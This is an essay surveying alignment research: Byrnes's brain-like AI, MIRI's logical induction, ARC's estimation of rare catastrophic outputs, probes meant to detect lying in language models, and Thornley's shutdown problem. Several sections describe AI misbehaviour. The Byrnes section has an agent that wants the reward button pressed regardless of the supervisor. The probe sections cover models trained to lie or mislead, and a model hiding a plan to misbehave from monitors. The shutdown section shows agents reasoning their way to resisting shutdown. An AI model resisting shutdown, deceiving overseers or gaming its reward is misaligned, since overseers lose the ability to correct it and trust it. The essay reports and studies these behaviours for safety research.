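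The smaller system can detect sugar on the tongue, but it has no concept of a friend or a debt. Genes cannot connect it directly to the brain cells that represent friends, because those cells acquire their meaning only through experience. Byrnes proposes that the link is learned: parts of the larger system predict the smaller one's reactions, and the actual reactions correct those predictions. Someone who falls ill after eating oysters may later feel sick at the thought of them. Abstract ideas can become attractive or unpleasant in the same way.

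The programmers of a brain-like AI would be in the same position as the genes. They could reward events that a computer can detect, but could not specify which of the AI's learned concepts it should come to value. If a supervisor rewards the AI by pressing a button whenever she is satisfied with its work, her satisfaction and the button press predict the reward equally well during training, so the AI may come to want the button pressed whether or not she is satisfied. Byrnes argues that such an AI would care nothing for people unless its designers gave it something like the innate drives behind human compassion. He has since spent much of his time trying to work out how those drives operate in the brain.

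Neuroscientists disagree about the first premise. Many think the cortex starts with a good deal of specialised structure. Byrnes allows for innate learning rules and large-scale wiring, which brings his view closer to theirs. His account of compassion is a hypothesis that still needs experimental support. It also applies less directly to today's language models, which learn much of their behaviour by imitating human text.

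The warning about ambiguous rewards has better support, but ML researchers reached it without neuroscience. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Byrnes's proposal about how people come to care for one another is more distinctive, but no comparable experiment has yet tested it in an AI system.

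## Logical induction and the mathematicians of agent foundations

Byrnes reasons about one kind of AI that nobody has built yet. Work in agent foundations is even more abstract, because researchers there try to prove theorems about any reasoner with limited computing power. Their best-known result is logical induction, which five researchers at MIRI published in 2016.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

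Probability theory has rules for learning from observations but none for learning by thinking. Suppose someone wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. She has not calculated it, so 10% seems a reasonable probability. She can find the answer without any further facts about the world if she has time to calculate it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why the standard rules of probability forbid her 10%. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic every statement implies every true statement. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. The philosopher Ian Hacking and others proposed applying the rule only after someone has proved the implication, but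 that doesn't settle what to believe before then.

MIRI cared about this because an advanced AI would face the same problem when reasoning about its own code or a successor it was designing. It would know the program but could not run every computation in advance.

### Probabilities as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% is a price of 30 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day and has to buy and sell at them. A slow process of deduction also adds to a list of proved theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

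A trader is a program that places orders each day. The time it takes to compute its strategy for day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying at 49.9 cents to selling at 50.

Some of the trader's shares may concern statements that nobody has settled yet. To value them, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling statements true or false that simple logic doesn't rule out, given the theorems proved so far. The trader has a net worth in each of these "plausible worlds". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

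The definition weakens an older test of rationality. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a person's probabilities are irrational if a bookmaker can construct a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which the person is certain to lose. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the person doesn't can always do this, so only someone who knows all of logic would pass. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the test but limited the bookmaker's computing power.

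They then proved that a computable logical inductor exists. The main obstacle was self-referential statements, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. At 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. But if a trader's orders vary continuously with the price, and it buys at one price and sells at another, it must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm finds such prices for a "supertrader" that combines the orders of many traders and adds more traders every day.

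### A trader in the digits of π

Suppose that each day brings a claim that a different digit of π is a 7, and that the market always charges 5 cents for it. The claim for day n has to concern a digit much further out than the nth, because a trader has time to calculate the nth digit. Garrabrant and colleagues choose the positions with the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for any efficient trader to calculate the digits in time. If there is no shortcut for predicting these digits, about a tenth of them will be 7s.

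A trader could exploit the low price as follows:

1. If it has no unsettled share, it looks at the price of the newest claim.
2. It buys one share at 8 cents or less, nothing at 9 cents or more, and a proportionate fraction in between.
3. It waits until deduction settles the digit, collects $1 or nothing, and starts again.

At 5 cents a share, 1,000 purchases cost $50 and return about $100. The trader might lose a few dollars to bad luck at the start, but if a tenth of the digits are 7s in the long run, its profits grow without limit while its losses stay bounded.

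The trader has to wait because, if it bought a share every day, it would accumulate shares in more and more unsettled claims. In the worst plausible world all of those claims are false, so its possible loss would keep growing and it would not count as exploiting the market.

A similar trader can profit by selling if the price stays too high, and traders with narrower margins can profit from smaller errors. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price of the newest claim must approach 10 cents. The price of each older claim eventually goes to $0 or $1.

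### Consequences and costs

Many of the other proofs also assume a flaw in the reasoner's beliefs and construct a trader that profits from it. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profit by buying low and selling high, so every price must approach a fixed value. These values satisfy the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0.

More surprisingly, a logical inductor can assign high probabilities to true statements long before deduction proves them. For example, a program might quickly produce true statements whose proofs take longer and longer to find, perhaps one day for the first, ten for the second and 100 for the third. After some point, the inductor gives the nth statement a probability close to 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might have learned to trust Srinivasa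 Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that earlier writers wanted in a good reasoner. Its algorithm was designed to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation. The best argument for the logical induction criterion is that ten more followed from these two. No reasoner can have all 17, because some of them conflict.

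The algorithm is far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". To limit what each trader can lose, it has to check the trader's holdings in every plausible world, and 100 logically independent statements give 2¹⁰⁰ such worlds, about 10³⁰. It also has to search for suitable prices.

The guarantees apply only in the long run, a deeper limitation that a faster computer would not remove. A market can be absurdly wrong for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor, so the theory does not determine what probability a mathematician should give the twin prime conjecture today. The algorithm also has no method for choosing which questions to spend more computation on, which any practical reasoner would need.

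### What the mathematicians contributed

Scott Garrabrant had been a doctoral student in combinatorics at UCLA, and Andrew Critch had a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had also studied mathematics. Jessica Taylor had studied computer science at Stanford, and Nate Soares had been a software engineer at Google.

Mathematical training shows in this work, which consists of definitions and proofs. The proof that stable prices exist, for instance, uses a fixed-point theorem from topology. But the Dutch book argument comes from philosophy and economics, and the limit on traders' running time comes from theoretical computer science. Garrabrant and colleagues say they were partly inspired by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued that any account of logical uncertainty must consider computational complexity.

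ML researchers also had some of the ideas behind logical induction. In 2012, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock used a prediction market as a learning algorithm, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their result as an extension of that idea to every sentence of a formal language. They also note that it resembles ensemble methods, which combine many predictors into one. An ML researcher might have found the mechanism familiar, but had little professional reason to ask how confident to be in an unproved theorem. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), appeared at a conference on rationality and knowledge rather than one on ML.

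### MIRI's change of course

MIRI had hoped that results like this would eventually help people design safe AI. In 2018 it announced that it was putting much of its effort into new research, most of which it would keep private. Work on agent foundations continued alongside it. In 2020 MIRI reported that the new research had largely failed.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research. It considered alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and wanted governments to stop development of more capable AI. Later that year it ended its agent foundations programme, mainly because of a lack of time, as Bensinger had suggested in 2021, and not because of a mistake in the mathematics.

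Infra-Bayesianism continues part of the programme. Vanessa Kosoy, who studied mathematics and was affiliated with MIRI, began publishing work on it with Alexander Appel in 2020. The theory deals with an agent whose surroundings are too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe completely. Many results about Bayesian learning assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than the world it lives in.

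An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a whole set of probability distributions. For example, it might state that every even-numbered bit in a sequence will be 0, and leave the odd-numbered bits completely open. The agent then chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result:

value of a policy = the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set

Under this rule, a bet that pays $1 if the next odd-numbered bit is 1 is worth nothing, because the set includes distributions in which that bit is always 0. A bet that pays $1 if the next even-numbered bit is 0 is worth the full $1. Economists had studied this decision rule since the 1980s. Kosoy and Appel adapted it to agents that learn over time, and in 2025 they published limits on how much reward such agents lose while learning. No one has yet reported that the theory has influenced how any company trains a model.

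Few people still work on agent foundations. Kosoy leads a research group called CORAL, and John Wentworth studies whether different minds would form the same concepts. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, worked with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on an extension of logical induction to decisions, which they published in 2023. MATS has offered its fellows projects with Demski and with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which asks for a strong background in mathematics.

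### Estimating what a network does without running it

Paul Christiano founded ARC, a nonprofit in Berkeley, in 2021. Its researchers also ask what to believe about a computation nobody has carried out, but in their case the computation is a neural network, and they can check their answers.

Their practical aim is to estimate the probability that a model will do something catastrophic. Sampling, which means running the model on many random inputs and counting the failures, is impractical when failures are very rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the model well enough to know about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately and multiply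 them, which would take about 3 million runs.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the computation and doesn't depend on unseen cases resembling seen ones. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the physicist Mike Winer illustrates this with the problem of finding the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

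Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 530 with a score of +1 and 470 with a score of −1. Sampling gives an average of 60/1,000, or 0.06. A mechanistic estimator starts with an argument that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It counts the surplus of 60 and assumes that the unchecked scores cancel out, which gives an average of 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. The true average is very close to zero. If the starting argument had been wrong, the estimate could have been very inaccurate, and ARC's researchers would then look for the structure that the argument had missed.

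ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm make mechanistic estimates at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. The explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network, because only the algorithm has to use it. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

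### The result for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) contains the strongest result so far. An MLP is a plain stack of layers without attention. The paper estimates the average output of an untrained MLP, whose weights are still at their random starting values, over random inputs.

Their algorithm passes a summary of all possible inputs through the network, one layer at a time. The summary consists of cumulants, which describe the shape of a distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the later ones measure departures from a bell curve. It is easy to calculate exactly how multiplying by a matrix changes the cumulants, but the algorithm has to approximate the effects of the nonlinear functions with a series.

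A single neuron's average output, for example, can be calculated without samples. If the neuron replaces negative inputs with zero, and its input follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. In a deep network, the inputs to later layers don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the algorithm tracks more cumulants to give a more accurate answer.

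For a network with n neurons per layer, a typical error of ε takes computing time proportional to

sampling: n²/ε²
the new algorithm: n/ε²

Wu and colleagues proved this for small errors, a fixed number of layers and polynomial nonlinear functions. They also tested the algorithm on networks with the more common ReLU function, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. It beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage increased as the events became rarer, which is what ARC needs for catastrophes. Deeper networks are harder because the errors build up from layer to layer.

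The team's backgrounds suit the problem. Victor Lecomte trained in theoretical computer science, as Christiano did, and Jacob Hilton has a doctorate in set theory and later worked on ML at OpenAI. Wilson Wu had led the study that reconciled the two accounts of group multiplication. Winer came from physics, where cumulants are a standard tool. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, by a visitor trained in statistical physics, describes the daily work as arguing at a whiteboard about combinatorics. But the approach had a precedent in ML. At a 2024 ML conference, Wright and colleagues presented a formula for passing averages and covariances through a network, which Wu and colleagues derive as a special case of their own.

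ARC also used the algorithm's estimates to train one network to imitate another, but this did not outperform ordinary training, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

ARC then opened the problem to the public in a contest with a prize pool of at least $100,000 (ARC, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). In the first phase, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. In the second, which closed on 17 October 2026, they had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*).

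One first-phase entry, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), scored 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. It ran every network on the same carefully balanced set of inputs and used a faster way to multiply matrices. A method can therefore beat random sampling without the kind of understanding that ARC wants, so a good score in the contest is only indirect evidence for ARC's theory.

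### Trained networks and the charge of irrelevance

A random network has not learned anything. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for such networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to follow a network through training, which the paper predicts will be much harder.

ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how difficult this is. It is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network for this task has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. ARC's researchers worked out by hand that it should fail on about one in 13,000 lists, which closely matches its measured error rate. They more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, and can estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling can.

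The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters and handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They found a neuron that tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another that measures how much the latest number raises the maximum. But most of the 16 neurons remain unexplained. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does.

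Critics have long complained that alignment theory has little to do with the AI systems people build. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, argued that MIRI's mathematical work had won fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. The complaint has proved largely correct for logical induction, since language models developed without it. Bensinger's defence is that the work was meant to clear up confusions first, which may be right but is hard to test.

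The complaint is less accurate for ARC, whose researchers have worked with trained language models. They tried to estimate the probability of very rare outputs, and their methods beat plain sampling. But the best methods searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output, so they still relied on running the model. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, reports that the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler models.

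The former ARC researcher David Matolcsi examined the weaknesses of ARC's agenda in a series of posts. One problem discussed in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that an explanation has limited space. If a model is secretly planning to misbehave later, the plan may contribute nothing to its performance in training, so an explanation of that performance could leave out the plan. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied that in 2026 ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions than a year earlier.

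Christiano returned as executive director in 2026 and defended the work in *Returning to ARC*. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he expects developers to have months or years to find an alternative in the middle of a crisis, so he wants some of the thinking done in advance. He is very confident that every behaviour of a network has an explanation, but thinks finding it is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

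A commenter objected that existing methods already fail to align existing models, so it makes little sense to ask whether they will scale. Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He also conceded that developers could push existing methods much further, and called this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC.

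ARC's work is still far from the models that companies deploy, but it is easier to prove wrong than MIRI's was, because researchers can test whether its algorithms beat sampling on a given network. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

Few ML-trained researchers have worked on either programme, so there is little to compare the mathematicians' results with. The 2012 market algorithm and the 2024 covariance formula suggest that ML researchers could have contributed more if they had been interested in the same questions. No ML group seems to have tried to reproduce logical induction by other means. ARC's contest is the nearest thing to a direct comparison, but it ranks entries by score, regardless of the entrants' training.

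## Reading a model's beliefs: an ML method and the philosophers' criticism

In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked in ARC's first technical report how to find out what a model knows when nobody can trust its answers. They called this problem eliciting latent knowledge. ARC later worked on a related problem, in which it tried to estimate what a network does without running it.

Training doesn't directly reward truth. A chatbot trained on human ratings, for example, may learn to give answers that raters like but can't check. If its activations still distinguish true statements from false ones, a probe might reveal when an answer contradicts what they represent as true.

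### Contrast-consistent search

A probe normally needs labelled examples, and people can only label statements whose truth they already know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers, at Berkeley and Peking University, expected few other features inside a model to fit this pattern.

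1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the activations for both versions. From each, subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Fit a linear probe that turns the activations into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Choose the probe with the lowest average of

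loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, which would make the first term zero but the second 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is zero only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the more accurate one, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

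CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In a test more relevant to deception, prompts began with wrongly answered questions to mislead the model. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%.

### How a probe can get zero loss without tracking truth

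Suppose a probe detects only whether a question mentions an animal, and answers "Yes" if it does:

| Question | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in France? | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but it gets half the answers wrong. A probe for any other feature that divides the questions into two groups would be just as consistent and confident. CCS therefore finds truth only if training happens to pick out truth.

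### Levinstein and Herrmann's tests

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein of the University of Illinois and Daniel Herrmann, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested CCS and a supervised probe on a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. Their paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), uses the supervised method of Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects.

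After training on other subjects, the supervised probes classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts correctly. When Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%. Accuracy below 50% suggests that the probes were partly insensitive to the "not". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%.

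For CCS, they used pairs of plain sentences and their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. In two of the three layers examined, the probes had mostly learned to detect the negation, which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent. They gave plain sentences an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones less than 0.04.

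This was not an exact replication. Burns and colleagues had used longer prompts, and their accuracy on the one model of the same general type was only about 62%. The philosophers' reported results also come from small nonlinear probes, and subtracting an average hides less from these than from a linear probe. Levinstein and Herrmann accepted that better normalisation might fix this failure, but they gave two arguments that the problem was more fundamental.

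The first criticism is that a probe may detect a property other than truth. Researchers can only label statements that are settled and unambiguous, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to verify online, so a supervised probe could detect any of these properties instead. Removing the labels and relying on coherence doesn't solve the problem, because the probability that a statement is true and widely believed and the probability that it is false or not widely believed also add up to one.

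The second argument is that information in a model counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Suppose a man's uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can forecast prices accurately by reversing whatever his uncle predicts. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but the forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. Similarly, the probabilities a probe extracts from a model's activations may be accurate even though the model never uses them.

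Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether language models have beliefs. They rejected some critics' argument that a system built only to predict words can't be sensitive to truth, because it confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Whether a model needs accurate beliefs to predict text is largely an empirical question.

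### Google DeepMind's proofs and experiments

Five months later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loophole in CCS exists for every binary feature of the questions. If a feature h equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. They also proved that, with a slightly corrected loss, any CCS probe can be turned into one that gives any chosen set of answers at the same loss.

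The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. The Google team therefore ran experiments. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS could no longer distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and many of its probes identified the random word perfectly.

They then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, Alice disliked capitalism, so she misclassified texts about companies but classified other texts correctly. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics. Principal component analysis, a standard method that ignores negation, made much the same predictions as CCS in ordinary tests,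 which suggests that CCS's special loss contributed little.

Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have similar problems. Representing what different groups of people believe should help a model predict internet text, and those beliefs may be as coherent as the model's own.

### Result, diagnosis and definition

Google DeepMind's version of the negative result is stronger because the team proved the general claim and controlled which feature the probes found. The work was not fully independent, since Farquhar and colleagues cited the philosophers' paper and thanked Levinstein for comments or conversations. But they would probably have reached the result anyway, because other alignment researchers had already identified much of the problem. In December 2022 Robert Huben suggested that a model able to play many roles might contain many truth-like features. In March 2023 Fabien Roger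 built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy.

The philosophers' experiments also depended on code and datasets from the ML researchers Azaria and Mitchell, and on computing time from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

Their training made more difference to the definition of belief. Farquhar and colleagues set that question aside, saying that what mattered to them was whatever makes a model's predictions consistently successful. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, tried to answer it. They proposed four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like:

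- **Accuracy:** The state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Otherwise it couldn't help explain the model's success.
- **Coherence:** It respects logic and survives rephrasing. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict.
- **Uniformity:** The same way of reading the state works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
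- **Use:** The model relies on the state to decide what to output. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it might recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain.

All four can be met to varying degrees. Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy alone, and Burns and colleagues relied mainly on coherence. The earlier experiments showed how each can fail when used alone.

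The accuracy and coherence conditions come largely from philosophy. Donald Davidson and David Lewis had argued that to make sense of someone's beliefs, an interpreter must assume that many of them are true or reasonable, and decision theorists usually require degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability. The use condition closely resembles a test that Jacqueline Harding had earlier proposed for representations of grammar. ML researchers were already running such tests. Marks and Tegmark had swapped a model's apparent representations of true and false to see whether its answers changed.

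Uniformity is more of a practical requirement. A model could store its beliefs differently for every subject, but then nobody could read them in new cases. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledged some weak evidence that models do store beliefs in different ways. Marks and Tegmark had found different directions for plain and negated statements about cities.

Use is the hardest condition to test. True beliefs help a deceptive model as much as an honest one, so researchers can't predict how a belief should affect the output without knowing what the model is trying to do. Even a representation that meets all four conditions might not be the model's own belief. For example, a model's estimate of what most experts think could be accurate, fairly coherent, uniform and useful.

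### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Methods without labels still tend to find whatever is most prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, tested CCS and several newer methods at MATS and Anthropic. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had described a fix, but it did not change the 2026 paper's overall conclusion. The 2026 paper built on the Google DeepMind paper and did not cite the philosophers.

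Probes trained with labels often do better, but they can learn properties that merely accompany truth, as Levinstein and Herrmann had warned. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one test they asked "What is 7+6?", required the answer in square brackets, and compared "(13)" with "[11]". The score was how often a probe ranked a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all but one scored below 0.4, so they usually favoured the wrong answer that followed the instruction. The remaining probe ranked false answers above true ones throughout another test.

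Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple facts, including examples in which the model was told to give a false answer. The probe scored 1.000 on three tests of this kind, which its training data was designed to help it pass. It also scored 0.976 at picking out true answers when the model was told to play characters such as a flat-earther. But on a newer model, an earlier probe did almost perfectly on the same three tests and scored only 0.171 when the model played characters, so other misleading properties probably remain.

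*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also found that how well a probe works depends on its training examples. Probes trained only on cooperative contexts scored near zero at a model's final layer, while probes trained on both cooperative and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned from rewards to answer falsely. But someone monitoring a deployed model may not have examples of the deception they are looking for. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes 13 models trained to lie, whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie.

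Berger (2026), a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, raised a different problem in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. People can deceive without saying anything false. In a famous American case, a witness was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one. This was true, but it hid that he had had accounts himself.

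For each of 97 questions, Berger compared a lie, an honest answer and an answer that was misleading but not false. Across three small models, probes trained on isolated statements flagged 79–84% of the lies but only 47–57% of the misleading answers. Training the probes on short dialogues raised the share of misleading answers they flagged to 64–83%. The experiment came directly from an old philosophical distinction between lying and deceiving. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues likewise argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that deception takes several forms and that developers should match probes to the kind they are worried about.

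None of this work seems to have tested one internal state against all four of the philosophers' conditions. Von Klinski and colleagues say their results support some of the philosophers' concerns, but they define a model's belief as what its default assistant consistently says. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer, evaluating probes on 16 models by five criteria, three of which (correlation, generalisation and manipulation) resemble accuracy, uniformity and use. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on coherence and reports that models' measured beliefs are rarely exactly coherent but usually need only modest adjustments to become so, at least for simple factual statements.

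The use condition also matters for safety. Berger warns that if a model can deceive people without using its representation of truth, changing that representation may not stop the deception.

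## Philosophers' proposals put into training: shutdown and Claude's constitution

Levinstein and Herrmann tested what models already contained, while other philosophers have tried to influence how developers train them. Elliott Thornley designed a reward scheme meant to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown. He was in Oxford's philosophy faculty when he published his first results on the subject. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith led the writing of Claude's constitution, a long document that Anthropic uses to try to shape its models' character.

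### Why an ordinary agent interferes with its off-switch

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues posed it in 2015 and showed that an agent that maximises expected utility often has a reason to interfere with the button. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley proved three theorems that cover more kinds of agent.

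Suppose an agent expects to make 10 paperclips if it keeps running and 4 if somebody shuts it down. It puts the chance of a press at 90% if it leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. Its expected output is then

leave the button alone: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6
try to prevent the press: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4

An agent with even a slight preference for staying on has a reason to stop its shutdown button from being pressed, while one that preferred shutdown would try to get the button pressed. Thornley's first theorem reaches this conclusion without assuming that the agent assigns numerical values to outcomes. It does assume that the agent's preferences are consistent in several ways, and that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself.

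An agent with no preference either way would have no such motive, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely be indifferent. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, a slight improvement to the long run will make the agent prefer it. A competent agent must notice small differences, so it will usually prefer one or the other. The third theorem is that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later, and an agent needs patience to be useful for long tasks.

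Thornley meant the theorems as a guide to solutions. An agent that reliably doesn't interfere with the shutdown button must violate at least one of their conditions, so he looked for one that an agent could violate and still be useful. In 2024 he found no obvious candidate.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

He settled on completeness, which makes ties fragile in the way just described. Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST). A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters before shutdown. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

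| Options | Ordinary agent | POST agent |
|---|---|---|
| Short run with 1 coin, or short run with 2 | Always 2 coins | Always 2 coins |
| Long run with 1 coin, or long run with 3 | Always 3 coins | Always 3 coins |
| Short run with 2 coins, or long run with 3 | Always the long run | Either, at random |
| Short run with 2 coins, or long run with 100 | Always the long run | Either, at random |

The last row shows the difference from ordinary indifference, since even 97 extra coins don't break the tie.

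Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown at random. Outside simple test environments, he says, an agent can't choose how long it runs, only between actions that make each length more or less likely. He argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference among them, just as someone content to settle a question with a coin flip has no reason to buy a biased coin.

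Suppose a paperclip-making agent can allow shutdown or resist it. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of stopping late with 3. Resisting reverses the odds but uses up one paperclip, leaving 0 if the agent stops early and 2 if it stops late. Allowing shutdown yields 1.2 paperclips on average and resisting yields 1.8, so an ordinary maximiser resists. A POST agent of the kind Thornley describes compares the two actions separately for each stopping time. Allowing shutdown is better whether it stops early (1 against 0) or late (3 against 2), so it allows shutdown. Thornley calls this property neutrality.

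The argument's main attraction is that it doesn't require the agent to have good goals. Thornley intends it as a backup in case training produces an agent that wants the wrong things. It does require that resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. Neutrality would not stop an agent from building its factory on top of the shutdown button if that happened to be the most convenient site. Thornley therefore proposes several ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block all of them by accident.

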